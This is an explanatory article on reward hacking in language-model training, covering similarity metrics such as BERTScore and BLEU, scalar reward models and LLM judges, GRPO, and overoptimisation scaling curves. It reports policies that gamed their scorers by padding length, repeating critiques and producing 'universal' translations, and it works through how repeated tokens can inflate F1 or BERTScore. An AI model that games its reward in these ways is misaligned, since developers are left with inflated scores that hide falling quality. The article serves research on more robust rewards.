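# Reward hacking of neural rewards in language-model training: similarity metrics, learned reward models and LLM judges

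## How a neural model comes to set the reward in language-model training

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, a stage called post-training. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scorer gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. When no simple program can do the scoring, developers use a second neural network. That network makes mistakes, and the model can learn to write text that triggers them. Its scores then rise without any improvement at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

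### Imitation, preference and verification

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest form of post-training. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. The method needs no scorer, but somebody has to supply every example.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, which is easier than writing them. OpenAI's researchers described the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers used the rankings from 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, they trained the language model on 31,000 further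 prompts, using only the reward model to score its responses. The contractors had agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, so even a reward model that reproduced their judgements perfectly would have reproduced considerable disagreement.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed program. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open post-training recipe that kept the RLHF objective. The program compares a final answer with a known one, or checks that a response obeys a stated constraint, and gives a set reward for a pass and none for a failure. For code, the program can be a suite of tests.

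### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, and a response sampled from it during training is a rollout. At each training step, the policy takes a batch of prompts and writes several rollouts for each, which differ because sampling is random. The scorer rates every rollout, the algorithm updates the policy's weights, and the updated policy writes the rollouts for the next batch. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run with 32 questions per step, 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored responses. People could not score that many, so the scorer has to be automatic even when it measures human taste.

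DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids that additional network, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

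Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a group of four rollouts has rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the first two rollouts more likely and the last two less likely. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

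The formula discards the absolute level of the scores. Four poor rollouts with scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 get the same advantages as four rollouts with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Small and perhaps meaningless differences in a neural scorer's ratings of bad answers can therefore affect the update as much as real differences in quality. The basic version of GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a rollout scored well only because of its opening phrase, the update makes both that phrase and everything after it more likely.

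Most versions of this training also include a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, which is often the model before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates the penalty from the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. If q is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, the penalty is q − ln q − 1, which is zero when the probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce a piece of text, q is 0.1 and the penalty is about 1.40.

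A coefficient then scales this penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, which reduces 1.40 to 0.056. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, which reduces it to 0.0014, compared with advantages of around 1. Its developers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. OpenAI's team had subtracted the penalty from the reward itself, with the stated aim of limiting over-optimisation of the reward model.

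### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score the policy trains on. The true reward is the quality the designer wants, such as a correct diagnosis or a faithful translation. Experimenters can't measure the true reward directly during training, so they estimate it with a hidden checker, a stronger judge or people. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the proxy reward by exploiting scoring errors while the true reward stalls or falls.

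A scorer that only accepts or rejects responses can make a false positive, by accepting a wrong response, or a false negative, by rejecting a correct one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the example of a string-matching program that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". They define the false-positive rate as a share of the incorrect responses, so a low rate can still leave many wrong responses among those rewarded. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are correct and the scorer has a false-positive rate of 5%. It accepts 45 of the 900 wrong responses, and if it also accepts all 100 correct ones, close to a third of the responses it rewards are wrong.

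To see how such errors affect the update, suppose the scorer judges two of the four rollouts correctly, accepting the first and rejecting the third. But it wrongly accepts the second answer and rejects the correct fourth answer because of its notation. An error-free scorer would have produced advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The actual scores push the policy towards the second answer and away from the fourth.

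Whether the push adds up over many groups depends on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi point out that the policy can learn to trigger an error that depends on a property of the response, such as a keyword, but cannot learn to repeat a random one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that many developers round rewards to 0 or 1 to reduce exploitation. Rounding removes small differences in score but not false positives.

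Concern about reward hacking predates the post-training of language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described reward hacking as a research problem, giving the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguished reward gaming, in which the reward function wrongly gives a high score to bad behaviour, from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the scoring process. A policy that can only write text for a judge to read can hack its reward only by gaming.

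*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) then gave a formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three rooms, and its owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, even though it omits the kitchen.

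Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant. This means that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but not necessarily that training will make that change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) brings the definition closer to practice by defining reward hacking relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward for that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. This test is stricter than the one above because it excludes runs in which the proxy rises sharply while the true reward stays flat.

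### Why a network does the scoring

Even if a fixed program is harder to fool than a network, language-model training uses neural rewards because programs can check few kinds of answer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of mathematical problems from real exams had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify. For exam questions from many subjects, including medicine, law and economics, the share was 45.4%. The reference answers in their school mathematics test set averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the level, compared with roughly one word in the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Two correct answers of that length will seldom match as strings, and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) warns that strict matching is likely to produce false negatives.

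Other tasks have no single right answer to match. Two good translations of a paragraph may share few phrases. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* that a long-form response has to balance coherence, fluency and informativeness, which are hard to define with discrete rules. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) names clinical advice and scientific exposition as other tasks that programmatic checks cannot assess.

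Developers have responded by using rules to score some tasks and neural models to score others. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company used rules wherever they could validate an answer, and a reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) kept rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, but used model-based verifiers for science and mathematics questions. It reports that this approach beat a standard rule-based mathematics checker by an average of 2.0% in tests over 450 training steps. Neural models now also score questions with known answers, because rules reject too many good answers or cannot parse them.

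A neural reward is any reward that a neural network computes. The main kinds differ in what the network gets to read.

| Kind of neural reward | What it reads | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity metric, such as BERTScore | The response and a reference text | A number for how closely the two texts match |
| Scalar reward model | The prompt and the response | One number on an open scale, learned from preferences |
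| LLM judge with a reference answer | The question, the reference answer and all or part of the response | Accept or reject, or the probability of "accept" |
| LLM judge with a rubric | The prompt, the response and a list of weighted criteria | Met or not met for each criterion, combined into one number |

BERTScore matches the tokens of two texts by the similarity of their embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent words in context. An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to grade responses. Su and colleagues used a judge that outputs a single 0 or 1, and the probability of that token can serve as a graded score. The judge receives only the last non-empty line of the response, without the reasoning that precedes it.

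A rubric judge assesses a response against many separate criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each prompt has its own criteria, some with negative weights for faults to avoid, and GRPO uses the sum of the weighted verdicts as the reward. This approach is fast becoming the default for open-ended tasks, according to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. Its drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that it depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

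These kinds of neural reward overlap, and people may be involved only indirectly in "human feedback". To train the model that scored helpfulness in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek collected 66,000 preference pairs by having DeepSeek-V3 judge which of two responses was better. The scoring model learned to predict those judgments, and a third language model was trained on its predictions.

### Ordinary text and selected text

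Developers can test a scorer before training by comparing its verdicts on a fixed set of responses with those of people or another model. Su and colleagues compared their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, exceeded 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in the other subjects. This agreement is excellent, but it was measured on the test set, and training changes the responses being scored.

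Suppose one response in a thousand contains an odd phrase that makes the judge accept any response. In a test, the phrase lowers the judge's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so nobody notices it. In a training run of 5.3 million rollouts, the policy would write the phrase more than 5,000 times even if its frequency never grew. The frequency will grow, because GRPO makes the phrase more likely whenever a rollout containing it is rewarded and others in its group are not.

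Graded scores have a similar problem even without a magic phrase. Each score reflects both quality and error, so a procedure that keeps favouring the highest scores selects for both. Once quality becomes hard to improve, further gains come mainly from error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* anticipated this in its discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A cleaning robot's use of bleach may ordinarily track how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. The paper also warned that a learned reward function with many input dimensions may be open to hacking if its values are pathologically high along even one of them.

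Few studies directly measure the gap between testing and training. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. This compares generators of different strengths rather than following one policy through training. Gupta and Joshi also note that almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs, and that nobody has yet measured in reinforcement learning how much such audits understate the problem.

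Some evaluations could not reveal reward hacking. In Su and colleagues' experiments, policies trained against the 72-billion-parameter judge scored 62.7% on mathematics, compared with 58.8% for those trained against an off-the-shelf judge a tenth of its size. The larger judge also graded the test, so any weakness in it that the policies had learned to exploit in training could have raised their test scores as well.

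Experience with RLHF gives stronger reasons for concern. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites earlier summarisation work in which trained models produced text that the reward function scored very highly but human raters scored badly. In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek's researchers suggested that an old reward model may not suffice as the policy changes, and they tried retraining it on the policy's newer responses. For *DeepSeek-R1*, they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

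## BERTScore and other similarity rewards

A similarity reward scores a response by how closely it resembles a reference text. Datasets for supervised fine-tuning already pair each prompt with a reference, so developers can use them for reinforcement learning without collecting preferences or training a reward model. The best-known neural similarity metric is BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019 to evaluate generated text. Evaluators usually average it over a whole test set, where errors on single texts partly cancel. Training is more demanding because the reward has to rank a few responses that one model gave to the same prompt, and these often differ only in details.

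### From embeddings to a score

To compute BERTScore, a program splits the response and the reference into tokens and runs each text through a pretrained network such as BERT. The network gives every token an embedding that depends on the words around it, so "bank" has different embeddings in "river bank" and "bank loan". The program takes the cosine between the embeddings of each response token and each reference token, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each token, it keeps only the highest cosine with any token in the other text, so several tokens may match the same one.

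Precision (P) averages these best cosines over the m tokens of the response, y₁ to yₘ. Recall (R) averages them over the n tokens of the reference, x₁ to xₙ. F1 combines the two:

P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision falls when the response contains material unlike anything in the reference, and recall falls when it leaves something out.

Suppose the reference is "take 5 mg daily" and each word is one token. Assume these cosine similarities between token embeddings: 0.99 for the same word in two slightly different sentences, 0.91 for "50" and "5", 0.84 for "each" and "daily", and 0.89 for "day" and "daily". Three responses then score as follows.

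| Response | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take 5 mg daily | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| take 50 mg daily | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.80 |
| take 5 mg each day | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.952 | 0.68 |

A tenfold overdose scores higher than a correct instruction in different words. These cosines are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. A network learns its embeddings from the contexts in which words occur, and "5" and "50" occur in similar contexts. The problem is worse in longer texts, because every token counts equally unless the user gives rare words more weight. If the response and reference were 185 tokens each, the same wrong number would lower F1 by only about 0.0005.

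The last column shows baseline rescaling. Raw scores cluster near the top of the scale because even unrelated sentences contain tokens with fairly high cosines. The rescaled score is (F1 − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences, here assumed to be 0.85. Rescaling widens the gap between the overdose and the paraphrase from 0.018 to 0.12 but leaves their order unchanged. It also makes no difference to GRPO, whose normalisation cancels any uniform shift or stretch, unless developers clip the scores or add them to other rewards before normalising.

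### Small gaps and full-sized advantages

*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Liang, Li and colleagues) reports a case in which BERTScore reversed the human ranking of two responses. The prompt was "Sign the petition to save The Exorcist! Respond in 66 words." One model response objected in 688 words that nobody can literally save a work of fiction. Another praised the petition in 58 words. People rated the first 1 out of 5 and the second 4, but the first had a BERTScore of 0.82 and the second 0.80.

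If these two responses formed a GRPO group, the 0.02 gap between their scores would have the same effect on the update as a gap of 1. The mean would be 0.81 and the standard deviation 0.01, so the long response would have an advantage of +1 and the short one −1. A larger group can dilute the error. If two more responses scored 0.72 and 0.70, the advantages of the long and short responses would be +1.18 and +0.78, and the update would favour both, though it would still favour the long, wrong response more. The damage is therefore greatest when all the responses in a group have similar scores, which is also when differences in BERTScore are least informative.

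Liang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it can't show how often BERTScore reverses a ranking. ROUGE-L, a metric based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, ranked the pair correctly, with scores of 0.06 and 0.08. That gap is as small as BERTScore's, and GRPO would have magnified it just as much.

Errors like these can spoil training in two ways. If the scorer can't distinguish better outputs from worse ones, score differences within a group have little to do with quality, and the updates don't add up to an improvement. This wastes the training run but doesn't necessarily produce any pattern in the rollouts. The second way is reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the scorer and a pattern that reliably raises the score spreads through the rollouts.

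### Training on scores that do not discriminate

Li and colleagues compared four rewards in otherwise similar GRPO runs: BERTScore, ROUGE-L, a three-billion-parameter reward model called GRM, and their own PrefBERT. PrefBERT has 150 million parameters and also uses a reference text, but unlike BERTScore, it processes the reference and the response together. They trained it on about 19,000 examples to predict quality ratings from 1 to 5, so it can learn which differences matter to raters. On the Exorcist pair, its scores were 0.45 for the long response and 0.82 for the short one.

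The policies started from Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which were already trained to follow instructions. They trained on about 29,500 prompts from three datasets of long-form answers. GPT-4 then rated their responses to test prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. For the 3B models, four of the researchers also rated responses to 150 prompts without seeing which model wrote each response.

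| Training | GPT-4 rating, 1.5B | GPT-4 rating, 3B | Human rating, 3B | Mean length, 3B (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO with GRM | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

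GPT-4 rated both models lower after training on BERTScore, while people rated the 3B model about the same as before. PrefBERT did better on every measure, but small differences in the human ratings deserve little weight because PrefBERT's published overall mean of 3.36 is lower than its score on each of the three datasets, which is impossible for an average of those scores. The difference is clearer in the share of responses that people rated 4 or higher, which was 51% for PrefBERT, 41% for BERTScore and 38% for the starting model.

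Only the GRM run shows clear exploitation. By step 60, the policy was writing up to the 1,024-token limit. GPT-4 rated its responses highest on average among the trained policies, but people rated them well below the starting model's.

The BERTScore run is harder to classify. Over training, the reward rose by 0.05 with ROUGE-L and by 0.25 with BERTScore. Li and colleagues describe both changes as minimal, and suggest that the signal was too weak and left the policies with vague, generic answers. Yet 0.25 is more than twelve times the gap between the two Exorcist responses, if the training curve uses the same scale. The policy evidently learned to write responses closer to the references, but people did not find them much better. The responses were slightly shorter than the starting model's and repeated slightly fewer word pairs, so neither padding nor repetition explains the gain. One generic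 answer that the researchers criticise defined three AI technologies when the prompt had asked the model to categorise them, but the much larger Qwen2.5-72B did the same.

The references may explain some of the decline. One of the three datasets, ELI5, consists of questions and answers from a Reddit forum. On its test questions, the share of the 1.5B model's responses that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher fell from 49% to 0.9% after training on BERTScore. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references reduced it to 2.6%, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to casual and sometimes incorrect Reddit answers. Rewarding a model for similarity to such answers should lower its quality in the same way, even if the metric measures similarity perfectly. The study did not test this explanation by training with better references.

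Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) offer a cleaner test of discrimination in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. Their model tries to reconstruct a short text from an activation, a vector taken from inside another language model that has just read the text. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. For each input, they sampled eight reconstructions, scored them, and paired the best with the worst. A separate language model, Qwen3-32B, then judged how well the trained model's reconstructions supported answers to questions about the gist and details of the original text.

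Training on pairs selected by BERTScore alone improved none of the three scores. The average BERTScore went from 0.424 to 0.423, the gist score from 0.254 to 0.247, and the detail score from 0.335 to 0.332. When the pairs were selected by gist score instead, the gist score rose to 0.363 and the detail score to 0.422, even though BERTScore fell to 0.348. The same judge supplied the gist reward and measured the result, which may make that run look better than it was. This objection does not apply to the BERTScore run, where BERTScore did not rise even though it was used to select the pairs.

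The proxy reward did not rise, so this was not exploitation, and the design left little room for it. Zhao and colleagues drew all candidates from the model before DPO, so BERTScore was never used to choose among the updated model's responses. They also excluded highly repetitive candidates from the preferred responses and required the preferred text to match names and numbers at least as well as the rejected text. The result therefore cannot show what would happen in online reinforcement learning, where the policy can build on whatever earned a high reward in the last step.

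The researchers scored names and numbers with a rule-based program that extracts the proper nouns and numerals from both texts and computes the F1 of the two sets, counting only exact matches. If the source contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024", and the reconstruction contains "Alice" and "London", the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. In the dosage example, this rule would give "50 mg" a score of 0 and "5 mg each day" a score of 1. It would also give "five mg" a score of 0, because it does not match number words to numerals. Choosing the DPO pairs by this rule alone raised the name-and-number score from 0.232 to 0.242 but hardly changed the gist and detail scores.

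Similarity metrics can also give a high score to a text that gets an important detail wrong. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) studies world models that predict, in text, what an AI agent will see after it acts. Two descriptions of the same room may be nearly identical except for whether the door is locked, and that difference can determine what the agent should do next. The paper notes that BERTScore and ROUGE-L do not consider the agent's action. It finds the same weakness in LLM judges that compare only the content of the two descriptions, so replacing embeddings with a larger model does not necessarily solve the problem.

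Some developers use BERTScore as one reward among several. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to speak as a film character after watching a clip. It used GRPO with separate rewards for output format, for agreement between the model's description and the video, for reasoning that made the reference line more probable, and for the BERTScore F1 between the model's line and the reference. Each reward was normalised within the group before the rewards were weighted and summed. This put even tiny differences in BERTScore on the same scale as differences in the other rewards before weighting.

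The best combination gave the video and reasoning rewards weights of 0.8 and the other two weights of 1.0. It raised the GPT-5-mini judge's average rating from 69.17 for the starting model to 73.13. With all four weights at 1.0, the score for staying in character while reacting to the scene was 70.54. Raising only the BERTScore weight to 1.2 reduced that score to 67.29, with an overall average of 70.26. The researchers attribute the drop to surface-level matching of the final line. This explanation is plausible, but their main results come from single training runs, so a difference of about three points may partly reflect chance. They also did not test the system without BERTScore, so its contribution at a weight of 1.0 is unknown.

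### Similarity rewards that policies exploited

The clearest recent example of a model exploiting a similarity reward is in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model to compare two responses, critique each and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can choose correctly by luck, so they added a reward for critiques that resembled those of human annotators. To measure the resemblance, they had another language model extract the main arguments from both sets of critiques and compute how much they overlapped, rather than using embeddings.

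The researchers first tried rewarding recall, the share of the human arguments that the policy's critiques covered. The policy learned to write too many critiques, because each one was another chance of a match and wrong ones were not penalized. The training reward rose while benchmark performance fell. Before training, a recall score from Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most accurate method on 49 critiques that the researchers labelled by hand. It agreed with the labels 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the corresponding F1 score. However, those critiques came from models that were not rewarded for writing more of them.

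F1 includes precision, so it penalises irrelevant critiques. Longer runs also used a second network to predict the similarity reward where human critiques were missing. In these runs, the policy exploited the reward by repeating identical critiques instead. Its responses became excessively long, and the similarity reward rose while the accuracy of its choices declined.

A policy can raise its F1 score by repeating a point it has already made. Suppose the human annotators made two points and the policy makes one of them plus one irrelevant point. Precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5, just short of the bonus, which the researchers gave only for scores above 0.5. If the policy instead makes its good point five times and the scorer counts every copy as a match, precision rises to 5/6, recall stays at 1/2, and F1 becomes 0.625, which is enough for the bonus. The researchers responded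 by instructing the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. Length penalties are another possible remedy.

BERTScore's formulas can be exploited in the same two ways. If the other embeddings stay fixed, extra tokens cannot lower recall, because each reference token keeps its best match unless an added token matches it better. Repeating a well-matched token can raise precision. With the cosines assumed earlier, adding "daily daily" to "take 50 mg daily" increases precision from 0.970 to 0.977 and F1 from 0.970 to 0.973. In practice, repetition also changes the embeddings of the surrounding words, so the gain is not guaranteed. Li and colleagues' BERTScore policy did not exploit the metric this way.

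*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) provides older evidence from machine translation. Yan and colleagues trained translation systems with minimum risk training, which samples several translations of a sentence and shifts probability towards those with better scores. They used two neural metrics to compute the scores. BLEURT had been fine-tuned by its developers on human ratings, while BARTScore scores a text by the probability that a pretrained network assigns to it. They found "universal" translations, sentences that scored highly whatever the source text said. They traced the defect partly to biases in the metrics' training data, and made the metrics more robust by adding token-level constraints.

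The problem returned when researchers moved to quality-estimation models, which score a translation without a reference. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He et al., 2024) reports that the reward kept rising during training while translation quality declined, because the quality-estimation model sometimes scored wrong translations highly. The researchers used simple rules to detect faulty translations and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each one.

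### Why BLEU worked as a reward

Given this record, an even cruder metric might be expected to do worse. BLEU is a fixed program from machine translation that counts matching sequences of words. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used it as a GRPO reward for general instruction following and obtained results close to those of a trained reward model. Its formula is:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ ln pₙ), for n from 1 to 4

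Here pₙ is the share of the response's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference, and wₙ is the weight for sequences of length n. A sequence counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the response is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the response.

BLEU treats the dosage error differently from BERTScore. Changing "5" to "50" preserves three of the four words, but only one of the three adjacent word pairs and none of the three-word sequences. Adding "daily daily" lowers the score because the reference contains the word only once. But BLEU also heavily penalizes harmless rewording, so "take 5 mg each day" loses many of its matches.

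Before training, the researchers checked how often BLEU matched people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. With five references written by language models, it did so 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an eight-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave more than 72% agreement, but one from Qwen2.5-0.5B gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 69.5%, probably because they were about 4.5 times as long as the responses.

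They then trained three models on 5,000 prompts and averaged their scores on four instruction-following benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO, random reward | GRPO, reward model | GRPO, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 35.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 25.8 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | not tested | 31.6 | 32.2 |

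The random-reward runs rule out the possibility that any reward at all would have produced the gains. Chang and colleagues also report that human evaluators rated the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained policies about equally good, and that the BLEU-trained policies gave more factually grounded answers. Earlier attempts to train on BLEU and similar metrics had led to unstable training and poorer output.

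Exact matching may partly explain BLEU's advantage, since it leaves a policy fewer easy ways to gain points than a comparison of embeddings does. But ROUGE-L also relies on exact matches, and it did no better than BERTScore overall in Li and colleagues' experiments. In the pairwise test in *BLEUBERI*, BERTScore and ROUGE-L agreed with people about as often as BLEU did.

The training set-up explains more of the difference between the two results. Chang and colleagues started with pretrained models, though they first fine-tuned Llama to handle chat prompts. Such models improve by moving towards almost any competent answer. After training, all three still scored 5.8 to 7.9 points below their official instruction-tuned versions. Li and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models, which had less to gain from imitating references and could be harmed more by poor ones.

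The choice of prompts probably helped too. From a pool of 50,000, Chang and colleagues selected the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's responses had the lowest BLEU scores. They found that training worked best on these prompts, which left the most room for genuine improvement. Most tasks in the pool involved writing, and BLEU agreed poorly with the reward models on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different. The runs were also short. One pass through 5,000 prompts gives a policy far less opportunity to find a scorer's weaknesses than the millions of rollouts in a large training run, so *BLEUBERI* is better evidence that BLEU can improve a model than that it can withstand prolonged optimisation.

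## Learned reward models that output a single score

A scalar reward model can score a response without the reference text that a similarity metric needs. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a reward head, a final layer that turns the network's internal vector for the whole text into one number.

### How preferences become a score

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links annotators' choices between two responses to scores. If the two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the first wins with probability

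P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Training adjusts the network to minimise −ln P, where P is the probability that the scores imply for the annotator's choice. If both responses have the same score, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, P is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, so pairs scored in the wrong order have the largest effect on the weights.

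The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score would not change the result, so a score of 7 means little without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The formula also omits the annotator's reasons, so the model can lower its loss by giving higher scores for any feature that occurs more often in preferred responses, whether or not that feature made them better.

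Length is the standard example. In the chatbot comparisons that Chang and colleagues used to test BLEU, always choosing the longer response matched people's choices 65.1% of the time. A reward model that could measure only length would do best on this data by scoring the longer response 0.62 points higher, because a 0.62-point lead corresponds to a probability of 0.651. This would cut the average loss from 0.693 to 0.647. A real reward model can use better features, but it will keep some of the length bonus as long as length predicts choices that those features don't predict.

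People may favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. A policy can then get a higher score by padding its answers without adding information. Careful, knowledgeable writers may also use bulleted lists and a confident tone more often, but a policy can produce either without improving the content.

The training data also can't show where a correlation stops holding. If longer answers are better throughout the data, the network may learn that longer is always better, even at lengths no annotator saw. OpenAI researchers observed policies that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The policy trained on the GRM reward model, described in the previous section, is a more recent case.

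### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how such errors build up. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken too many human ratings, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90,000 of those pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the true reward.

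They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a fixed language model writes n responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases, they used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting responses had moved from those of the starting policy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the distribution, so they took its square root, d = √KL, as their measure of distance. The gold score then followed two simple curves:

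Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of that score. The coefficient α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly losses increase with d. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. They note that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

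Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β exp(α/β − 1).

In an example with invented values, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
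|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4.0 | 54.6 |
| Gold gain at the peak | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 16 | 403 |

With best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score would peak at about n = 147 and disappear at about n = 24 million. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. As the KL divergence rose from 4 to 16, the proxy gain would double while the gold gain fell to zero, so a developer who watched only the proxy score would not notice the loss.

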